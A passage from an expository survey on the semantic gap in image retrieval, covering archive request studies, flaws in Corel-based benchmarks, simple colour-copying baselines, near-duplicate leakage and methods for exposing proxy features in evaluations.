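Another classification, by John Eakins and Margaret Graham, sorts queries into three levels by what it takes to answer them. A query about primitive features, such as Pavlidis's "all images with a lot of red", concerns only colour, texture, shape and similar properties. A query about derived features, such as a request for a fridge, requires identifying what the picture shows. A query about abstract attributes, such as a request for pictures of suffering, requires reasoning about the meaning or purpose of what the picture shows. *Surveying the Reality of Semantic Image Retrieval* (Enser, Sandom and Lewis, 2005) places the semantic gap between primitive features and the other two levels. Researchers can use the scheme to compare the kinds of query a system can answer with the kinds its users make.

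In *Mind the Gap*, Hare, Lewis and colleagues (2006) arranged descriptions of the image in a similar order, from the raw image to descriptors (their word for feature vectors), objects, labels for the objects, and finally the full meaning. In their example, the labels for a photograph are "wolf", "road" and "snow", while the full meaning is that a wolf is on a road with snow at the roadside, in Yosemite National Park, at a particular moment on 24 January 2004.

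They then divided the semantic gap into two parts, one from descriptors to labels and the other from labels to full meaning. A program might correctly label people and buildings and still fail to recognise a demonstration involving police and students. Occasionally a system can get from pixels to meaning, as when a robot identifies parts on a conveyor belt. For ordinary photographs, most automatic attempts to bridge the gap dealt with the first part, while users mostly described the images they wanted by meaning, or at best by label.

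Proxies can arise in either section of the semantic gap. A program that uses grass to identify a horse relies on a proxy between descriptors and labels. A program that labelled every object correctly could still use police as a proxy for a demonstration, and so mistake a police parade for one. Checking the object labels would not reveal this error.

### The requests people actually made

Several studies compared these classifications with what people asked picture and film archives to find. Sandom and Enser (2003), in *Archival moving imagery in the digital environment*, analysed requests to eleven film collections and found that nearly 70% were for a uniquely named person, group, place, event or time, or a combination of these. Hare and colleagues give the figure as 68% of requests with at least one such element, and quote a request for "Stirling Moss winning Kentish 100 Trophy at Brands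 Hatch, 30 August 1968". In their experience with still and moving images, requests based on primitive features were "very rare indeed", but they give no count, so this is weaker evidence than the 68%.

Enser, Sandom and Lewis (2005) note in *Automatic Annotation of Images from the Practitioner Perspective* that experiments on automatic annotation generally used small vocabularies of words such as "sunrise", "beach" and "horse". Archive users made much more specific requests, such as one for a particular class of steam locomotive, freshly overhauled, at the Derby works. A program with a perfect score for "locomotive" would have narrowed that search but couldn't have completed it. Many researchers also wanted users to submit an example picture or a set of descriptors, whereas most users preferred to describe what they wanted in words.

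Some requests depended on facts that no camera could have recorded. One person wanted "the first microscope", and another wanted the first Wembley cup final. Being first is a fact about history, and looking at the microscope would not reveal it. Other requests specified what the picture must not show, such as grand prix racing with "dramatic shots, but not crashing". Enser and colleagues conclude that for identity and significance, somebody has to write the fact down at some point, however good visual analysis becomes.

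The levels of query could not easily distinguish "a locomotive" from one named locomotive. In *Towards a comprehensive survey of the semantic gap in visual image retrieval*, Enser and Sandom proposed separating the two by dividing content into perceptual, generic interpretive and specific interpretive. For *Facing the reality of semantic image retrieval*, Enser, Sandom and colleagues assembled a test collection from real requests, the images selected in response and their catalogue entries. They used it to assess the techniques of the day, which they found had limited potential.

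Hertzum (2003), in *Requests for information from a film archive*, examined a year of e-mails to one archive and found that people described what they needed by a broad range of attributes, including a film's production and context as well as its content and subject. This also supports the view that people's needs go well beyond visible objects.

All of these requests went to archives, however, and the largest number in Enser and colleagues' survey came from publishing. The survey left out informal searching on the web. People who write to an archivist also know that the archivist will search captions, so they may leave out anything that is hard to put into words. Masson, Olesen and colleagues observe in *Exploring Digitised Moving Image Collections* that work on digitised film had concentrated on retrieval by keywords and similar descriptors. Their own project turned to visual analysis.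 Captions also fail when a subject becomes important only after the picture was captioned. Pavlidis recalls reporters searching for pictures of President Clinton with Monica Lewinsky, whom few archives would have had reason to tag before the scandal.

Enser and colleagues thought that one kind of visual matching, shape recognition, did suit trademarks and technical drawings, which have no background to confuse with the subject. These are fairly narrow domains, so the request studies and the classification of domains both suggest that the early methods could work in narrow domains. The studies are good evidence that researchers had neglected the needs of a large professional market, but weaker evidence of what people would have searched for if visual search had worked.

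### Finding the same building or a similar one

By 2020, neural networks had replaced most hand-designed features. In *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, Barz and Denzler (2020) tested whether this had narrowed the semantic gap. They distinguished instance retrieval, which looks for the same object as in the query, from semantic retrieval, which looks for pictures of the same category, in any sense the user has in mind. Instance retrieval is a form of target search, and semantic retrieval covers most broader kinds of search.

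Barz and Denzler ran several of the decade's leading methods on both tasks. The instance test used photographs of landmark buildings in Oxford. The semantic test used 25,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which people had labelled with concepts such as "lake", "sunset" and "portrait", and a result counted as relevant if it shared the query's concept. MAP rose steadily from the older methods to the newer ones on the Oxford buildings, but fell slightly on the Flickr pictures. They concluded that the semantic gap had, if anything, grown.

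The way developers trained some of these networks makes the result less surprising. One influential method used triplets of photographs: a query a, another picture p of the same landmark, and a picture n of a different landmark. If d is the distance between two feature vectors and m is a chosen margin, the standard loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Suppose the query a shows a church, p shows the same church from another side and n shows a different church. With d(a, p) = 0.5, d(a, n) = 0.6 and m = 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training can reduce it by moving the different church further from the query. But that church is a correct result for a user who wants pictures of churches, so moving it away makes their search worse. Barz and Denzler give a similar but more general explanation, that researchers had tuned the features to fine visual detail, which semantic retrieval needs less.

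The experiment used only one semantic data set, with 25 concepts, so it can't show how far the result extends. A search for "melancholy" or "daydreaming" might have produced different results. But the experiment does show that progress on a well-defined search doesn't always carry over to a vaguer one, even with more powerful features.

Since then, developers have trained vision-language models such as CLIP on huge numbers of images paired with text from the web. *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025) reports that users can now describe the attributes they want in words, and that these models handle complex queries and categories absent from their training. In effect, the web text supplied many of the facts that Enser and colleagues thought somebody would have to provide in writing.

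The difficulty has partly moved to instance retrieval, the task of finding a particular object. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) leaves open how well embedding models designed for semantic retrieval can find one exact product under industrial conditions. *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) compared LamRA, which has generic retrieval training, with the general-purpose model Qwen on instance retrieval. LamRA did better in only a few categories of object, which the paper attributes to its generic training. In the 2020 work, training models to match the same object made them worse at matching meaning, and the newer comparison suggests that training for meaning can also make them worse at matching objects.

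### Comparing the old classes with present-day failures

A modern system may fail because it lacks information or a capability, because its objective is misspecified, or because it has learned the wrong goal from a correct objective.

The sensory gap corresponds well to missing information. If a photograph doesn't show whether the minister is made of cardboard, a better objective or more training won't settle the question for that photograph. A tester can often check for missing information by showing the same picture to a knowledgeable person. This check also matters for proxies. If a fence hides the horse, the grass may be the best available evidence, and a system that relies on it has made a reasonable guess. To show that relying on grass is a fault, the tester needs a picture in which the horse is visible.

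Modern systems can also lose information internally, much as a histogram does. In many vision-language models, a component called a connector converts the image encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared searches for similar bird photographs using the vectors before and after this step. With the later vectors, recall within the first five results fell by 41.4% for LLaVA and by 18.8% for Idefics2, but improved for Qwen2.5-VL. The language model may still be able to extract details that a simple distance between vectors does not reflect, so a fall in recall doesn't prove that the information is gone. Even so, a tester can check the connector before attributing a failure to the goal.

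Narrow domains resemble training distributions, the range of conditions that a system's training data cover. A retrieval system built for lithographs and a network trained on one hospital's scans may both work well within their usual conditions and badly outside them. The resemblance is incomplete because the old classification measured how much pictures vary, not which properties vary together. A training set could include horses of every breed, in every season and from every angle, and still show all of them on grass. It would count as fairly broad under the old classification, but none of its pictures would separate the horse from the grass, which is the proxy.

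Misspecified objectives also have clear precedents. A program that compares primitive features has the wrong objective for a user who wants a derived one, as does a measure built for target search when it is used for category search. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a closely related problem called specification uncertainty. It assumes that designers could write down their preferences given enough time, but are uncertain about the right specification because they have not done that work. A retrieval user who submits a single photograph is in much the same position.

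Marklund and colleagues also grade how bad the outcome is, which retrieval researchers did not do in their classification. They compare an agent's performance with a baseline, the value of what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, but not catastrophically. The outcome is more catastrophic the closer performance falls to the value of events unrelated to human preferences. Retrieval researchers had little need for such a scale, because a bad ranking wastes the user's time but leaves the collection intact.

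None of the retrieval classes describes a system that competently pursues a goal other than the user's. Suppose two programs each return 50 pictures to a user who wants horses, and each list contains 5 horses. One program picked pictures at random, and the other filled the remaining 45 places with empty meadows. Both have a precision of 0.10, and both fail to match what the user meant. The retrieval classes can't distinguish these failures because the classes concern the distance between a description and a meaning. For someone investigating goal misgeneralization, the difference between the programs is the main finding, because only the second is doing a recognisable task well.

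For a user who wants pictures of any church, the networks in Barz and Denzler's experiment had a misspecified objective, because their training rewarded finding the same church. They may look like an exception because they do this competently. The failure would have been goal misgeneralization if the developers had set out to reward matches of category, but every matching pair in the training data had happened to show the same building. The trained network might have behaved identically in that case, so a tester would need to know what the developers had rewarded as well as what the network did.

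### Whether the gap is mainly about intent

Some researchers regard the semantic gap as mostly a problem of finding out what the user wants. *Recent Advance in Content-based Image Retrieval* (2017) calls this the "intention gap" and ranks it first among the field's challenges. An example picture, a colour map or a sketch usually conveys too little, so the survey recommends involving the user more, for instance by letting them mark the relevant region or state whether the results should be near-copies or merely similar in colour and texture.

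Dumitrescu and Santini (2009) go further in *Context based semantics for multimodal retrieval*, arguing that meaning arises when somebody interprets a document in a particular situation and is not a property of the document itself. A search system should therefore represent the activity the search is part of, rather than try to store the document's meaning. On this view, a program that returns meadows for a photograph of a horse on grass may have no wrong feature to correct, because some users would have wanted meadows.

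This is a serious objection to treating every semantic gap as a case of proxy features, and it fits the original definition, which refers to a user in a given situation. Barz and Denzler largely accept the point about queries, writing that the query image alone can rarely determine the user's exact objective. In one of their examples, a painting of a woman at a castle window could equally be a query for maids, daydreaming, old-fashioned rooms or a melancholy mood.

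Ambiguity does not explain all the failures. Someone who asks for Marie Curie has stated the intention quite precisely, but early systems had no feature that could identify her. Barz and Denzler reduced the ambiguity in their semantic test by using only the 3,054 pictures with a single label as queries, and the newer methods still did slightly worse. A tester can check whether ambiguity caused a failure by making the request explicit. If the user adds that the horse matters and the background does not, and the program can take this instruction into account but still ranks the empty meadow above the horse on the beach, then the failure is not due to an ambiguous request.

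The emphasis on intent also suggests a closer parallel with learned goals than the old failure classes provide. A single query photograph resembles a training set with one example. A photograph of a horse on grass fits a search for horses or a search for meadows, just as the all-grass training pictures described earlier fit a rule that detects grass. A retrieval program can show its user a picture of a horse on a beach to mark as relevant or not. Ordinary training on a fixed set of labels has no such step, so the developers have to think of including such a picture themselves.

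## What benchmark scores hid and simple baselines revealed

For years, many researchers tested image retrieval systems on photographs that Corel, a Canadian software company, sold on compact discs, sorted by theme. This in effect let Corel decide whether the tests included scenes such as a horse on a beach. Systems often scored well on these pictures, but researchers found how little a good score required when they ran very simple programs on the same tests. One program copied captions from pictures with similar colours and came close to the best published method.

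### A hundred pictures to a disc

Corel made the discs for customers who needed pictures to print. An early review, zisman.ca's *Photos on Disk*, recommended the $49.95 packages to desktop publishers who wanted digitised photographs without royalties. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for one package, *Corel professional photos*, lists themes such as food, churches, auto racing, underwater life and fireworks. According to Grubinger's survey of test collections in *Analysis and Evaluation of Visual Information Retrieval*, there were more than 800 discs, each with 100 colour photographs from one category. Some categories were as broad as "winter" and a few as abstract as "yellow". Professional photographers had taken the pictures, which were high-resolution for the time.

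The disc titles also gave researchers a substitute for human relevance judgements, a use Corel had not had in mind. Such judgements take people a long time to make, and a complete set for 2,000 pictures and 50 queries would require 100,000 of them. Huiskes and Lew (2008) report in *Performance Evaluation of Relevance Feedback Methods* that most studies of systems that learn from a user's feedback counted an image as relevant exactly when it had the right category label. Researchers could also skip the image processing, because the UCI KDD Archive's *Corel Image Features* (1999) supplied colour and texture measurements for 68,040 of the pictures.

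Testing with Corel's categories was an improvement on earlier practice, since developers could at least run hundreds of queries and calculate an average. Müller, Müller and colleagues (1999) recall in *Performance Evaluation in Content-Based Image Retrieval* that early reports often just printed the results of one or more example queries, which the developers could choose because they had turned out well.

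Few groups used the same pictures. At $49.95 each, 800 discs would have cost about $40,000, and copyright prevented groups from sharing their copies. According to Huiskes and Lew, most groups tested on 50 categories, 20, or even fewer, usually without explaining their choice. Grubinger notes that more than 20 papers on image retrieval appeared at one conference in 2001, each using a different database.

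### The same system with a different score

The choice of categories affects a score partly by changing how many wrong pictures a program could return. If a collection has 20 categories of 100 pictures, a program that ranks them at random has an expected precision of 100/2,000 = 0.05. With all 800 categories, its expected precision is 100/80,000, or about 0.001. A precision of 0.10 is therefore twice as good as chance in the smaller collection and 80 times as good in the larger one.

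The choice of images also affects the score through how much the categories look alike. A small selection of discs can contain groups whose images resemble each other but look very different from those in other groups. Müller and colleagues wrote in 1999 that "it is not too hard to distinguish sunsets from underwater images of fish!" A program that measures only the balance of orange and blue would manage it. They also mention studies whose developers had removed images that looked too different from the rest, which raises the score by discarding images that don't look typical of their category. In a test of horse retrieval, those could include the horse on the beach.

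Huiskes and Lew credit *The Truth About Corel* (Müller, Marchand-Maillet and Pun, 2002) with a detailed analysis of how researchers can inflate performance by testing on a few chosen categories, and by other practices such as how they select the query images. For example, searching with only the most typical sunset on the disc will give better results than searching with every picture on it in turn. A reader who sees only the final average can't tell whether a higher score comes from such choices or from a better system. The warning had limited effect, since in 2008 Huiskes and Lew could still list eight recent articles that used self-chosen Corel categories.

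Corel's labels could also make a good system look worse. Huiskes and Lew point out that if the "night" disc defines which pictures show night, then night scenes on the "Paris" and "volcano" discs count as errors. If a program that recognises night returns 100 night scenes, 60 of them from the "night" disc, its measured precision is 0.60. Another program that responds only to a visual style common on that disc might return 100 pictures, 80 of them from the disc, and score 0.80. The label is itself a proxy, because the researcher uses the disc a picture came from to stand for what the picture shows.

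How good a system looks also depends on the measure. A system can reach a recall of 1 by returning the whole collection, and it can often keep precision high by returning very little, so Müller and colleagues recommended that researchers report the two together or state how many images the system returned. They also warned against graphs that show only part of the range, since these can leave out the part where the system does badly. In the VisualSEEk sunset search described earlier, histograms did better at the top of the ranking and colour sets did better when the search had to find every sunset, so a developer could have presented either method as the better one.

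Both measures assume a fixed list of relevant images, which is a problem if, as Smeulders and colleagues observed, people's judgements of pictures are unstable. Experiments cited by Müller and colleagues support this, as users often judged the same image differently. Using disc titles hides the disagreement because every user gets the same list. A later test set was meant to improve on this by scoring how similar each image was to the query. According to Princeton University's *About the Corel-Princeton Image Similarity Benchmark*, it contains 10,000 random Corel images, and the scores for similar images came from a study of 121 people. However, it has only eight query images, so each one accounts for an eighth of any average.

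### Tests that developers did not choose

Text retrieval researchers had partly solved similar problems through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992. At this annual event, every group searches the same documents for the same topics and submits ranked lists by a deadline, after which assessors judge the results. Several image retrieval researchers wanted something similar. Müller, Geissbuhler and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Image Retrieval Applications*, report that TREC turned down a request to include content-based image retrieval because no distributable image database seemed large enough. Their university also asked Corel for low-resolution copies of its pictures for a shared test, but got no answer. An independent effort called the Benchathlon began with discussions in 2001 and held its first workshop in 2002,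 but never compared systems.

Two campaigns to evaluate image and video retrieval began in the early 2000s. TREC added a video track in 2001, which became a separate event, TRECVID, in 2003. By then it had 24 participating groups and more than 130 hours of video, and its tasks ranged from finding the boundaries between shots to searching for a described scene. ImageCLEF began in 2003 as part of a European forum on searching across languages. Each of its queries consisted of a written description and one example image.

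In ImageCLEF's first year, none of the six participating groups used a visual method. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the pictures, historic photographs from St Andrews that were mostly in shades of grey or brown, and to queries that depended on what the pictures meant. The lack of colour makes this poor evidence about how colour-based systems would have done on modern photographs. The second reason is more telling because, once someone else wrote the queries, developers of visual methods faced requests much like those that archives received. For 2004 the organisers added a more visual task with almost 9,000 medical images, and ten groups took part in each of the two tasks.

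These campaigns removed the developers' freedom to choose convenient pictures, queries and measures, but did less to address proxies that all the systems shared. Assessors cannot inspect every picture in a large collection for every topic, so TREC-style events use pooling, in which assessors judge only images drawn from the participants' results. If every participating system finds sunsets by their orange colour, a grey sunset may never enter the pool, and it will then count as irrelevant in the final scores. Including both text-based and visual systems reduces this risk because they are likely to miss different pictures.

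Grubinger also records the criticisms that a shared data set can define and restrict the problem researchers work on, and that the systems of the time weren't good enough to be worth comparing. Grubinger answers, as do Müller and colleagues, that nobody could show an improvement without systematic evaluation. But Müller and colleagues concede that low-level features matched what users wanted only sometimes, perhaps by chance. Ranking systems on a shared test would not reveal which successes were due to chance.

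### Matching a published model with colour alone

By 2002, researchers working on automatic annotation had a shared test. In this task, a program learns from captioned pictures and then predicts words for new ones. Pinar Duygulu and three co-authors had assembled 5,000 captioned Corel pictures and divided them into 4,500 for training and 500 for testing. Most pictures had four words each, such as "birds, sea, sun, waves". Because everyone used the same division, researchers could compare their scores directly, and published scores rose year after year.

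Yavlinsky, Schofield and Rüger, in *Automated Image Annotation Using Global Features and Robust Nonparametric Density Estimation*, tested how far a program could get without trying to identify any objects. Their simplest successful version used only colour. It grouped each picture's pixels into 16 clusters of similar colours and compared pictures by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of colours into another, if one imagines the colours as piles of earth. For each word w, the program estimated how typical a new picture x was of the n training pictures with that word:

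f(x | w) = (1/n) Σ (1/h) e^(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

Here d is the earth mover's distance and h, the bandwidth, determines how quickly a training picture's influence declines with distance. The program multiplied f(x | w) by the word's overall frequency in the training data and assigned the five words with the highest results. A training picture with exactly the same colours contributes a term proportional to e⁰ = 1. One at a distance of 5h contributes a term proportional to e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, so about 150 pictures at that distance count as much as one perfect match. If the training set contains a near-duplicate of a test picture, the near-duplicate's words can easily score highest.

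Annotation programs are usually scored by precision and recall, averaged over words. A word's recall is the fraction of test pictures with that word in their captions that the program also labelled with it, and its precision is the fraction of the program's uses of that word that were correct. The colour program had a precision of 0.16 and a recall of 0.19. A well-known published model, which divided each picture into regions and estimated how they related to words, had the same scores. Assigning words at random gave a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 0.02.

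Yavlinsky and colleagues reached 0.18 and 0.21 using the average colour and texture of nine equal rectangles. The best model in their comparison scored 0.24 and 0.25, so at this point one could argue that the better methods had learned something that simple features could not provide.

Yavlinsky and colleagues built a second test from 7,560 photographs in the Getty archive, using pictures from several vendors in the hope of avoiding "unrealistic correlations between keywords and image contents". On single-word searches, the colour program's MAP was 0.27 on the Corel pictures and 0.08 on Getty's, while random ranking scored between 0.02 and 0.03 on both. The vocabularies and the numbers of relevant pictures differ, so one can't attribute the whole difference to Corel's repetitiveness. But one would expect a higher score on Corel if colour was an unusually good guide to its captions. Yavlinsky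 and colleagues credited the strong results mostly to their distance measure, and added that the general homogeneity of photographic collections might also explain them.

### How a program learned the word "Kauai"

Tang and Lewis (2007), in *A Study of Quality Issues for Image Auto-Annotation with the Corel Data-Set*, asked whether the test was too easy. They ran an even simpler program on the same 5,000 pictures. It described each picture with a single colour vector, found the closest training pictures and copied their words. It had no model of objects and did not estimate how any word related to any colour.

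| Method | Recall | Precision | Words correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early translation model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 49 |
| Region-based model | 0.19 | 0.16 | 107 |
| Copying by colour | 0.27 | 0.20 | 130 |
| Best published model | 0.29 | 0.23 | 137 |

Over three years, published models had raised recall from 0.04 to 0.29, but copying captions reached 0.27. Tang and Lewis also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the same colour vectors. It did about as well as the best published model, with a recall of 0.28 and a precision of 0.25.

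One correct answer shows how copying could work so well. For a test picture of people, the program predicted "Kauai", the name of a Hawaiian island. A person could hardly have learned to recognise the island from the training pictures. The program copied the word from a companion photograph, the nearest training picture by colour, which had the caption "Kauai, people". The two photographs look very similar, and their Corel file numbers are only five apart.

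The design of the test made this likely. The 5,000 pictures came from 50 discs, so on average 90 of each disc's 100 pictures were in the training set and 10 in the test set. The scoring also rewarded copying, because recall is averaged over 263 words and "Kauai" counts as much as "water", however few pictures it describes. If a word occurs in one test picture, copying it correctly adds 1/263, or about 0.004, to the mean recall. If a word occurs in 100 test pictures, a program has to get all 100 right to add the same amount.

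Tang and Lewis looked for other signs of repetition by measuring the colour distance from each Corel picture to its nearest neighbour, and doing the same for pictures they had collected from the web. For 73% of the Corel pictures, the nearest neighbour was closer than the average for the web pictures. Captions also repeated, with only 1,833 different word combinations among the 2,705 training pictures that had exactly four words.

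Tang and Lewis also counted the test pictures for which a program got all four words right. The copying program did this 45 times, and all 45 combinations already existed in the training set, which copying almost guarantees. The support vector machine did it 53 times, and 51 of the combinations existed. They infer that the classifier may have learned to associate whole pictures with whole captions, rather than objects with words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they do not report how many four-word captions in the test set also appeared in the training set. If nearly all did, a program that recognised each object would produce a similar count. The other two combinations, including "buildings, clothes, shops, street" for a street scene, show that the classifier could combine words in a way it had not seen.

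In 2008, Ameesh Makadia, Vladimir Pavlovic and Sanjiv Kumar took the idea further in *A New Baseline for Image Annotation*. Their method averaged several colour and texture distances with equal weights and copied keywords from the nearest training pictures. It outperformed the more elaborate published ones on the Corel pictures, and they proposed it as a baseline for new methods. A program would then have to score well above this baseline on the Corel test before anyone took the result as a sign that it had learned what objects look like.

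### Training on pictures from the web

If a program does well by finding training pictures nearly identical to the test pictures, it should do much worse when the training set has none. To test this, Tang and Lewis entered each of the 263 test words into Yahoo's image search and kept the first 20 results, giving them 5,260 training pictures with one word each. For a fair comparison, they also cut each Corel caption to one random word. Every method then assigned five words to each of the 500 Corel test pictures, or 2,500 words in total.

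| Method | Correct words, Corel training | Correct words, web training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by colour | 577 | 102 | 82% |
| Statistics of regions | 349 | 123 | 65% |
| Support vector machine | 767 | 118 | 85% |

Copying beat the region statistics by a wide margin with Corel training but lost to them with web training. A researcher who had used only the Corel pictures would have rejected the region statistics, which coped best with the switch. Tang and Lewis conclude that copying transfers less well than the other two methods, and that the support vector machine "maintains relatively good performance". With web training, the support vector machine did come first on both per-word averages, but its count of correct words fell by the largest share.

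The experiment can't establish how much of the fall from 577 to 102 came from losing the near-twins, because several other things changed at the same time. The web labels were noisy. For example, one picture was labeled "water" probably because it had appeared beside an article about drinking water. Even an accurate label could name a minor part of the picture. The web pictures also came from many sources and were often very small, while the test pictures were still professional photographs from Corel.

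Word frequencies changed too. In the web collection, every word had exactly 20 pictures, so "sky" was no more common than "Kauai". The Corel training set had the same common words as the test set, so a program could gain by favoring those words without looking closely at any picture. Losing this advantage probably accounts for some of the fall in the total number of correct words. Mean recall, which gives every word the same weight, fell somewhat less steeply for the copying program, from 0.19 to 0.053, or by 72%.

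A cleaner experiment would have kept the Corel captions and removed every training picture that closely resembled a test picture. A control could have removed the same number of pictures at random, to allow for the smaller training set. Any extra drop in score from removing the similar pictures would then be due to their similarity. The evidence that the Corel test rewarded colour similarity is still strong without this experiment, because it comes mainly from the copying program's score on the original test and does not depend on the web pictures.

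### How an average hides a proxy

The arithmetic behind such results is simple. Suppose that a test has 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers and that the proxy gives the right answer in 950 of them. A rule that uses only the proxy scores 95% overall. On the other 50, the distinguishing cases, it scores 0%. Compare it with a rule that uses the intended feature but makes a mistake in one case out of ten:

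| Rule | Correct where both agree (950) | Correct where they differ (50) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Intended feature, with errors | 855 | 45 | 90% |

Anyone who chooses by the overall score will choose the proxy. In general, if d is the share of distinguishing cases, a the accuracy on the other cases and b the accuracy on the distinguishing ones, then

overall accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × b.

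With d = 0.05, changing b from 0% to 100% moves the overall score by only five points. In the coloured-digit and horse examples, proxy and target always agree, so d is zero and b has no effect. Adding more cases from the same source makes the overall score more precise but doesn't change d.

A tester can avoid this problem by reporting b separately, and 50 cases are often enough. If the second rule's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 50 cases has a standard error of about four percentage points, so it is easy to tell from a rule that scores zero. Telling 90% from 85% would take several hundred cases. Finding the distinguishing cases is harder, because the tester needs some idea of what the proxy is.

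### Present-day versions of these checks

Worst-group accuracy applies this reasoning to modern classifiers. The tester divides test cases into groups, usually by combining the correct label with a suspected proxy, and reports the lowest group accuracy. In the 2026 Waterbirds experiments by Gowda and colleagues, described earlier, accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land was only 13% after ordinary training. If such pictures made up 1% of a test, raising their accuracy to 100% would improve the overall score by less than one percentage point.

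Like the distinguishing cases, this measure depends on someone thinking of the right groups. A network that relied on the photographer's framing of the bird, for example, could do equally well on every combination of bird and background. The lowest score is also unreliable when the groups are very small, because with many such groups one will probably do badly by chance.

A partial-input baseline requires less knowledge of what the proxy might be. The tester removes a part of the input that the task should require and trains a model on the rest. The colour program of Yavlinsky and colleagues was an early example, since it discarded shape, texture and position. Researchers later applied the method to language, including a popular test from the 2010s in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues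 reported in 2018 that a simple classifier that read only the second sentence got about 67% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording, such as "not" in contradictions.

Tests for models that answer questions about pictures have a similar weakness. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025), Ellis Brown, Jihan Yang and colleagues advise designers to try to cheat on their own tests before anyone else does. They train a language model on most of a test's questions and answers, without the pictures, and have it answer the remaining questions. They repeat this with a different part left out each time to estimate how easily each question can be answered without its picture. They found widespread non-visual clues in the four benchmarks they examined, and used the estimates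 to remove the most easily guessed questions from one of them. The same approach works for a model that scores written answers. If sorting the answers by length reproduces most of the human preferences in a test, a high score on that test is weak evidence that the model can judge quality.

Checking for near-duplicates addresses the "Kauai" problem directly. Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two of the most widely used sets of small photographs, had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. After they replaced these images with new ones, the error rates of standard networks rose, but the networks' ranking stayed much the same. The ranking did change in Tang and Lewis's experiment, but their training pictures and labels had changed as well. Removing duplicates may therefore affect the size of a score more than the ranking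 of similar methods.

Such a check also depends on how similarity is measured. Comparing colours would find the two photographs of Kauai, but might miss two photographs of the same people in the same place in different light. A strict threshold leaves near-duplicates in the training set, while a loose one also removes pictures that merely show the same subject, which the model needs to learn from.

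### What a strong baseline proves

If a simple program does well on a test, then a high score does not require the ability the test is supposed to measure. Anyone can inspect the program and see that it only compares colours, so a good score does not establish understanding. The same reasoning applies to trained agents. In the coin experiment, an agent that followed a fixed rule of running to the right-hand end of every level and avoiding the obstacles would have earned full reward in training, so full reward could not show that the trained agent had learned to seek the coin.

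The result does not show that any other program uses the same proxy. The best published model had almost the same recall on the Corel pictures as copying by colour, but it might have reached that score in a different way, just as two students can each get 27 questions out of 100 right without having any correct answers in common.

Comparing individual answers gives better evidence. Suppose a baseline and a model each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10. If they share 90, and give the same wrong answers, they may well be using the same cue. They may also be failing on the same blurred or mislabelled pictures, which any system would get wrong, so the tester should first remove the cases that a careful person can't answer either.

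A weak baseline doesn't show that a test is free of proxies. Yavlinsky and colleagues also tried texture alone on the Corel pictures and got a precision of 0.04 and a recall of 0.05, not far above chance. A tester who had tried nothing else might have concluded that the test required recognising objects, when colour alone was enough to match a published model. Sometimes no single part of the input predicts the answer but a combination does. In a set of pictures where green backgrounds indicate horses in summer and cows in winter, neither the background nor the season alone would predict the animal, but the two together would predict it perfectly.

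Even when a strong baseline shares most of a model's errors, this does not prove that the model depends on the cue, because the cue and the subject still occur together as usual in the test pictures. To check for that dependence, the tester has to change one and keep the other the same.

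## Testing the object and the background separately

The simplest way to change one cue and keep the other is to split the query image into object and background. Westerveld and de Vries (2003) did this with a photograph of a horse on grass in *Experimental Evaluation of a Generative Probabilistic Image Retrieval Model on 'Easy' Data*. Their search system found horses well in the Corel collection but had done badly on the TREC video data, and they wanted to know whether the Corel pictures explained the difference.

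### A score that adds up over small blocks

The system cut each picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It described every block by its position, ten numbers for its pattern of light and dark, and two for its colour. It then grouped similar blocks into eight clusters (a mixture of eight Gaussian distributions). For a horse on a lawn, one cluster might cover the grass and another the horse's coat. From the clusters of picture i, the system could calculate P(x | i), the probability that such a picture would produce a given block x. To search, it took all the blocks of the query and gave every picture in the collection the score

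score(i) = Σ log[ κ P(xⱼ | i) + (1 − κ) P(xⱼ) ].

Here P(xⱼ) is the block's probability in the whole collection, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term keeps one unusual block from ruining a picture's score.

The score is a sum over blocks, so it splits into a part from the horse and a part from the grass. Large areas therefore dominate, as they did in the histogram calculation with the horse and the meadow. A tester can also remove the horse from the query by leaving out its blocks, without painting anything in its place.

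Westerveld and de Vries used 39 Corel themes, searched with every picture in turn, and counted a result as relevant if it came from the query's theme. Mean average precision was 0.12 overall. It ranged from 0.05 for Peru, Namibia and Alaskan wildlife to 0.36 for English pub signs, and was 0.31 for Arabian horses. With themes of equal size, a random ranking would score about 0.03, so the system's score for horses was more than ten times the chance level. On the TREC video data the system scored about 0.03, although the chance level there may have been lower.

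### Which themes the system mixed up

The researchers then calculated confusion scores for every pair of themes. To find out how often a search for tigers brings up lions, for example, they kept the rankings for the tiger queries but recalculated MAP as if only the lion pictures were relevant.

A system that ranks by meaning should mostly confuse themes with related meanings. Some results fit this. Searches with beaches returned Greek islands, for example, and searches with "Indigenous People" returned "Lost Tribes". But searches with tropical plants also returned tropical sea life, and searches with Arabian horses returned country gardens and tropical plants relatively often. Gardens have little to do with horses, and Westerveld and de Vries thought the probable cause was the green backgrounds that pictures in all three themes share.

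Confusion scores require little extra work because they reuse existing rankings, and the tester does not have to choose a suspected proxy feature in advance. But they are weaker evidence, since lions and tigers could be confused because both are big cats or because both stand in dry grass, and the score would be the same. The system also retrieved some themes often regardless of the query, so a high score may reflect the retrieved theme more than the query theme.

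### The horse without the grass

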